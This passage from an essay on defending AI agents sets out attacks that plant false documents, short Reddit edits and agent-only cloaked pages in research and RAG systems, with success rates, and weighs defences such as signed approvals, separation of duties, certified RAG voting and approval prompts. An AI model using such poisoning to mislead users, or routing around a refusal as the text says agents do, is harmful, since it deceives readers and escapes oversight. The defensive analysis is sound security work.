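Defenders of structure can reply that when the assistant cannot trust an approval, it can queue the request for a person to decide instead of discarding the approval. Suppose the assistant reads 3,000 emails a month, of which 100 ask for refunds. Without structural limits, any of the 3,000 could trigger any of the assistant's tools, so the model has to handle all of them correctly. With an endorsement step, a clerk judges the 100 refund requests and can lose at most 400 euros on each. At two minutes per request, this takes three hours and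 twenty minutes a month. The system still needs judgement, but only at a known point.

The same reply works fairly well for shopping. If the software caps each purchase at 100 euros and agents go ahead with the payment in 28% of scams, the user loses at most 28 euros on average for each scam site the agent visits. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the agent meets such a site, but a bank or a marketplace could insure the risk.

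The reply is weaker for an assistant that handles everything in an executive's inbox. Each new kind of request needs its own endorsement step, and the executive may end up answering questions all day. Attackers can also work out who makes the judgements and focus on deceiving that person.

The two sides are closer in practice than the complaint suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves propose a layered design in which the model reasons about what is appropriate and a separate part of the system checks claims against reliable records. This check is an endorsement step that uses better evidence than the email.

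### When the product is a report

A research agent searches the web and writes a report. Non-interference would require it to write the same report whatever the web pages contained, which would make it useless. The designer also cannot easily limit the harm an error causes, because the reader decides what to do with the report. A false conclusion about a supplier could affect a 50-euro order or a merger.

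Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily research agents adopt false conclusions. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, each running on three different models. For each task, they invented a false conclusion, wrote documents that supported it but contained no instructions, and added these to the material the agent could retrieve. No report endorsed the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did when just one was added.

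When the false documents looked like academic papers, 61.0% of reports adopted their false conclusion, compared with 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Their position in the search results hardly mattered, but the rate rose from 40.5% when the agent encountered the false material before starting its research to 85.5% when it did so just before writing the report. Agents that saw it early had more opportunity to find other evidence, which may explain the gap. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three.

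An attacker may not need to write a whole paper. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) observed that research agents keep returning to the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. They simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to one of these pages to promote something that does not exist. With the agent Co-STORM, the altered text came up in 60.6% of runs, and 30.7% of all reports mentioned the invented item. In one case, adding 12 words led a report to describe a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin as highly recommended. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so newer models may be less easily misled.

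The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another test, SafeSearch, in which Dong and colleagues inserted one unreliable website into real search results. Across 300 cases, the attack success rate for the most vulnerable set-up was 90.5%. Misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage.

In all these experiments the agents only searched, read and wrote, as their users wanted, so a monitor would have had no reason to intervene. It could have stopped the agents from sending private files to a stranger, but that would not have made their reports more accurate.

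Some fixed rules do improve accuracy. An agent that ignores every page the public can edit is immune to the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, without judging any claims. However, they found that ignoring those pages made the reports worse. Their questions covered topics such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a restaurant, where other customers' advice is often useful.

Another option is to show the source of every claim and let the reader decide. This is less reliable if an attacker's website can recognise requests from research agents. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, such a website can show the false text only to the agent, so a reader who follows the citation finds a harmless page. The agent would have to keep a copy of the page it read so that the reader could check it.

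The reply that structure confines judgement to a few places is also much weaker here, because a report may contain a hundred factual claims from dozens of sources, and including a claim effectively endorses it. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of adding judgement to one of their agents. They instructed it to treat information as unverified until it found independent support, and they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, for the least and most affected of the three models in each row.

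| Defence | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% | 57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Both defences helped, but for one model combining them worked less well than using either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection of documents, so it could find the false ones again and treat them as confirmation.

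Structural defence is therefore not sufficient for this kind of agent, and somebody or something has to judge whether claims are true. This does not show that the judge must be superhuman. Zhu and colleagues used a false document only if five models with access to a search engine had all identified it as misleading, and those five included the three that ran the research agents. The three models could recognise the falsehoods when checking them was the whole task, but often failed to do so during a long investigation. Similarly, the shopping agents paid sites that they could identify as scams when asked. However, the experiment excluded any document that even one of the five models failed to identify as misleading, so it did not test the documents for which a better judge, or better evidence, would matter most.

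## Checking a claim by evidence from outside the message

A check is more useful when its evidence comes from a source the attacker cannot write to. The checking agent that Zhu and colleagues tried did not use such a source. For an email assistant, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest verifying cryptographically who sent a request, asking the user, or checking outside records. None of these requires the assistant to judge how plausible the email sounds. But each method verifies only a particular fact, and an attacker can still exploit what it leaves unchecked.

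### Signed approvals

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The department head keeps a private key, perhaps on her phone, and the company's software holds the matching public key. Her phone uses the private key and the text of an approval to compute a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If somebody then changes 400 euros to 4,000 in the text, the check fails. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature, however well they write.

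Suppose the refund assistant pays only when it has a signed approval that states the amount, the account, the trip, an expiry date and a serial number. Ordinary software checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to somebody who may approve refunds, and rejects any serial number that has already been used, so a dishonest colleague can't reuse an approval. Honest and forged requests now arrive with different evidence, so the indistinguishability theorem no longer applies to them.

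Signatures suit this case unusually well because the department head approves the refund by signing, so proof that she signed is also proof that she approved. A signature can't prove most other claims. A hotel's signature on an invoice for 400 euros proves that the hotel issued the invoice, but not that anybody stayed there. A department head who believes a false story about the trip will also produce a valid signature.

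In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's adaptive attack, the successful emails all exploited the assistant's inability to verify where a message came from. When a broad claim of consent failed, the attacker narrowed the claim until it covered exactly the action the attacker wanted. When the assistant lacked some detail, the attacker added it to the forged message from the user. An attacker cannot produce a signature by rewriting a message in these ways.

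However, the software must check the right signature. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing email, but that signature shows only which domain sent the email. If a real colleague quotes an invented reply from the department head, the email still passes a check of the server's signature.

To get the money, an attacker must now steal the private key, add a key to the list of approvers, or persuade the department head to sign. Persuading her is still social engineering, but she at least knows whether she has already agreed to the refund.

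### Calling a known number

A company without signing keys can check an emailed request through a second channel. A clerk calls the department head and asks whether she approved 400 euros for this trip. The clerk must take her number from the staff directory, because a forged email could supply an accomplice's number. The clerk must also place the call, because anybody could ring the clerk and imitate the department head. A call to her directory number reaches an impostor only if the impostor has taken over her phone line or altered the directory.

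The call proves only that whoever answered her phone said yes. She may have confused two trips, or may have agreed so she could get back to a meeting. Even so, the attacker now has to compromise two channels. If 1% of attackers could take over her mailbox, 1% could take over her phone, and the two were unrelated, only one in 10,000 could do both. But they are often related. A thief who steals an unlocked laptop that handles both her email and her calls controls both channels.

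### Separation of duties

A signature or a phone call can show that the department head approved the refund, but not that the trip took place. Businesses faced this problem long before AI agents. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark and David Wilson (1987) proposed an integrity model based on how companies prevent fraud and error. They distinguished records that agree with one another from records that match the world. A computer can enforce the first by checking that the books balance, but it cannot check whether a crate has reached the warehouse.

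Companies keep their records consistent with what actually happened through *separation of duties*, giving the steps of a transaction to different people. In Clark and Wilson's example, one person authorises a purchase, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the arrival of the invoice, and a fourth authorises payment after the other steps are complete. If one person did everything, they could order from a fictitious company and pay it, and the books would still balance. With four people, the fraud fails because the person who records arrivals has no delivery to record.

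Nobody in this arrangement has to be good at recognising lies. The warehouse worker counts crates, and the person who authorises payment compares three records. For the refund, the colleague could submit the request, the department head could approve it, and the company's card provider could report the hotel charge before an accounts clerk releases the money. The clerk would catch an invented approval because the department head's entry would be missing, and an invented trip because there would be no hotel charge.

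Clark and Wilson accept that people can still conspire, but say the method has worked very well in practice. They suggest choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators cannot rely on working together. Their model also includes regular audits, such as stock counts, that compare the records with the outside world. An audit may come too late to stop a payment, but it makes repeated fraud harder.

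A company would gain little by giving the four jobs to four copies of one model if all four read the same email, because a single lie about an order, a delivery and an invoice could get through every step. Agents can do these jobs, but the records they compare must come from different sources.

### Answering from each passage separately

An agent can check a claim about a public question, such as which drug works better, by comparing several sources, since there is no department head who can confirm the answer. Some methods of comparison have mathematical guarantees.

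*Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the usual technique for answering from documents. A program retrieves relevant passages and a model answers from all of them together, so one planted passage can affect how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. An ordinary program then combines the answers. A planted passage, whether it contains a lie or an instruction, can corrupt the answer based on it but cannot change the answers based on the other passages.

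For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a vote. Suppose eight of ten passages lead the model to answer A and two lead it to answer B. If an attacker replaces a passage that supported A with one that supports B, A loses a vote and B gains one, so A's lead shrinks by two. A therefore still wins after *k* replacements if its original lead exceeds 2*k*. Here the lead is six, so A still wins by 6 to 4 after two replacements. If the vote had started at 6 to 4, one replacement would have made it a tie and two would have made B the winner.

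Someone who sees only the final vote can use the same rule. If the vote is 8 to 2 for A and at most two passages are bad, A must also have won among the original passages.

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly more precise test, because planted passages push out the lowest-ranked passages rather than ones the attacker chooses. They count the votes of the passages that remain and require a lead of more than *k*. If the two lowest-ranked passages in the 6 to 4 vote both supported B, removing them would leave A ahead by 6 to 2. With two planted votes for B, A would still lead by 6 to 4.

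Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a planted page that mentions Mount Fuji fifty times can add only one to that keyword's count. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords that enough answers share, without seeing the passages. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word, again limiting how much any passage can contribute.

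Xiang and colleagues measured *certified accuracy*, the share of questions for which the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes in a given number of passages. With the attacker controlling one passage in ten, certified accuracy was 69 to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% on questions that needed a short written answer. Without an attack, accuracy was 78 to 81% and 53 to 71% respectively. The main tests used two small models from 2023 and only 100 questions per dataset. The exact figures therefore matter less than the guarantee that an adaptive attacker who stays within the assumed number of passages cannot push accuracy below the certified figure.

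Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a human could not answer accurately from the passages alone if more of them were malicious than useful. A superhuman reader limited to those passages would have the same problem.

### Later guarantees

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or word probabilities. Like RobustRAG, their system gets a separate answer from each document, but it then uses a second model to check the answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, and the main model reads those documents in full. If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, because attackers usually find it harder to reach the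 top of the search results.

If the second model never made a mistake, this would remove every planted document whenever fewer than half the documents were bad. If it does make mistakes, the guarantee holds only when at most a fifth of the documents are bad. The guarantee also allows fewer false contradictions as the number of honest documents grows. With eight honest documents, the second model can wrongly find a contradiction in no more than about 6% of pairs of honest documents. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that no defence can be both robust and accurate without a limit on the number of bad documents.

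*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents each possible group of passages as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points, and the model answers from the group at the ball's centre. Planted passages can move the centre only a limited distance if most groups contain none of them. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean.

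In one test with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, 71% of answers were correct and the attack succeeded on 1% of questions. But the guarantee limits distance in a space of meanings, which is not quite the same as limiting error, because a sentence saying that somebody approved a refund may lie very close to one saying that nobody did.

### Many pages from one source

All these guarantees depend on the number of bad passages, but one person can write many passages while posing as several people, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. An attacker who controls six of ten search results can win RobustRAG's vote by 6 to 4 without corrupting anyone else's page. Schlichtkrull adds that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, so bad pages may be numerous even when no single attacker wrote them all.

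Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested whether varied wording makes such an attack more effective. They gave a model ten passages for each of 500 questions. Six supported the same false answer, two supported the correct one, and two were ordinary search results.

| Model's answer | Six near-identical passages | Six differently worded passages |
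|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| The attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Declined to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Another answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model did badly in both cases, partly because the scoring required an exact match. But it gave the attacker's answer almost six times as often when the passages looked like the work of different people. A filter for overlapping words caught all the groups of near-copies and none of the reworded ones. A filter that compared meaning caught 86% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic. At a stricter setting, it caught 99% but flagged 12% of honest pairs.

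Sources can share an origin without anybody intending to deceive. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the example of three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One may have examined its accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers, or all three may have read the same credit-rating report. Their conclusions can look alike in both cases, but they provide much more evidence if the analysts used separate sources.

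Bara proves that the text of reports cannot always reveal whether one is a copy of another or they are independent. Suppose default and survival are equally likely beforehand, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both predict default. The probability of default is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first, but 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%, if the two are independent. The reports may be identical word for word in both cases, so even a perfect reader needs to know where they came from to tell which probability is correct.

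Treating estimates from the same source as independent can make their combined range much less reliable. In one experiment, a real language model estimated a fictional company's revenue from a memo, and a program combined its estimates into a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, that fell to 26.3%. When the program accounted for the shared memo, the figure stayed between 85% and 94%.

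An agent should therefore count origins, not pages, but it often cannot identify them. Bara notes that sources with an incentive to appear independent can hide what they copied, and that even an honest record cannot rule out a shared cause that nobody recorded. For example, someone who runs six websites to promote a product is unlikely to disclose that they have one owner. An agent can make the attack harder by requiring agreement among established organisations that gather their own information. The attacker must then deceive or compromise several of them, but the agent may miss useful information from smaller sources.

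Statistical scoring might help too. In an experiment in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), several sources agreed with one another by making generic, uninformative statements. A majority rule gave them the highest reliability scores, while a *peer-prediction* rule, which tries to reward informative answers instead of agreement alone, gave them very low scores. A group that agreed on a specific lie would be a harder test. Bara points out that two reports may be correlated because both describe the same fact or because one copied the other, and a rule that cannot distinguish these cases may reward copying.

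### Asking a person

Developers often leave the final check to the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents rely heavily on user approval, and cautions that tired users may ignore warnings or grant too much permission. Often the only alternative is to let a language model approve actions, and users may have little control over it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

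Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust, and a system that infers what the user wants from that record could get it wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was uninformative. The reports cover only problems, so they cannot show how often an approval prompt prevented harm.

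An approval prompt can mislead a careful reader. One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine step in installing software but runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, and that users who get no context are "essentially guessing".

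The prompt is worse still if a deceived model writes it. An assistant deceived by the refund email might ask, "Pay the refund that your department head approved?", which presents the attacker's claim in the assistant's words. Ordinary software should write the prompt from the payment details and the results of any checks. The prompt could show that the payment is 400 euros, that the account does not match the colleague's staff record, and that the expense system contains no approval. The user could then refuse without assessing the email.

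A person adds evidence when they know, or can find out, something the assistant does not know. The department head is the best person to ask because she knows whether she agreed, and her answer can serve as the approval. A user who attended the meeting where she agreed can also provide evidence. A clerk who sees only the email mostly adds another opinion about the same text.

Suppose the assistant and the clerk each believe 10% of forged approvals. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of forgeries fool both. But both read the same email, so the best forgeries will probably fool the clerk for the same reasons they fool the assistant. If the two always make the same mistakes, 10% of forgeries still fool both.

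Designers can reduce fatigue by asking the user less often. Some systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Others would interrupt only for risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes this as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, though no commercial product in its survey uses it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so the monitor should record what the user refused and block other ways of doing the same thing.

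### Claims with nothing to check against

Some claims leave no independent record. The department head may have approved the refund in conversation and then left the company. Paying only the refunds listed in the register still stops forgeries, but an honest traveller whose approval went unrecorded never gets the refund.

New claims are also hard to check, because early reports may all depend on one source. In the first hour after an earthquake, dozens of pages may report a collapsed bridge based on the same social media post. A vote among those pages would be nearly unanimous but would add almost no evidence beyond the post. Later reports from other witnesses often solve this problem, but an agent that must choose a route immediately cannot wait for them.

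A claim can be contested even when plenty of records bear on it. Two groups of economists can read the same studies and disagree about the effect of a tax. Signatures would prove who wrote each paper, and a vote would show which group had published more, but neither would show which group was right.

The evidence that would settle a prediction does not exist yet. In Schlichtkrull's example, an airline-ticket seller promises to return 90% of the price after three days. A signed contract proves that the seller made the promise, and past customers can say whether he kept earlier ones, but no record can show what he will do this time. A payment service could hold the money until the three days have passed, so the buyer would not have to trust him.

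Better-than-human judgement could help most with contested claims and predictions, where much of the relevant evidence is public but hard to weigh. An exceptional forecaster might estimate from similar offers that the seller has a 5% chance of paying. The agent would need that estimate only if the user wanted to buy without the payment service.
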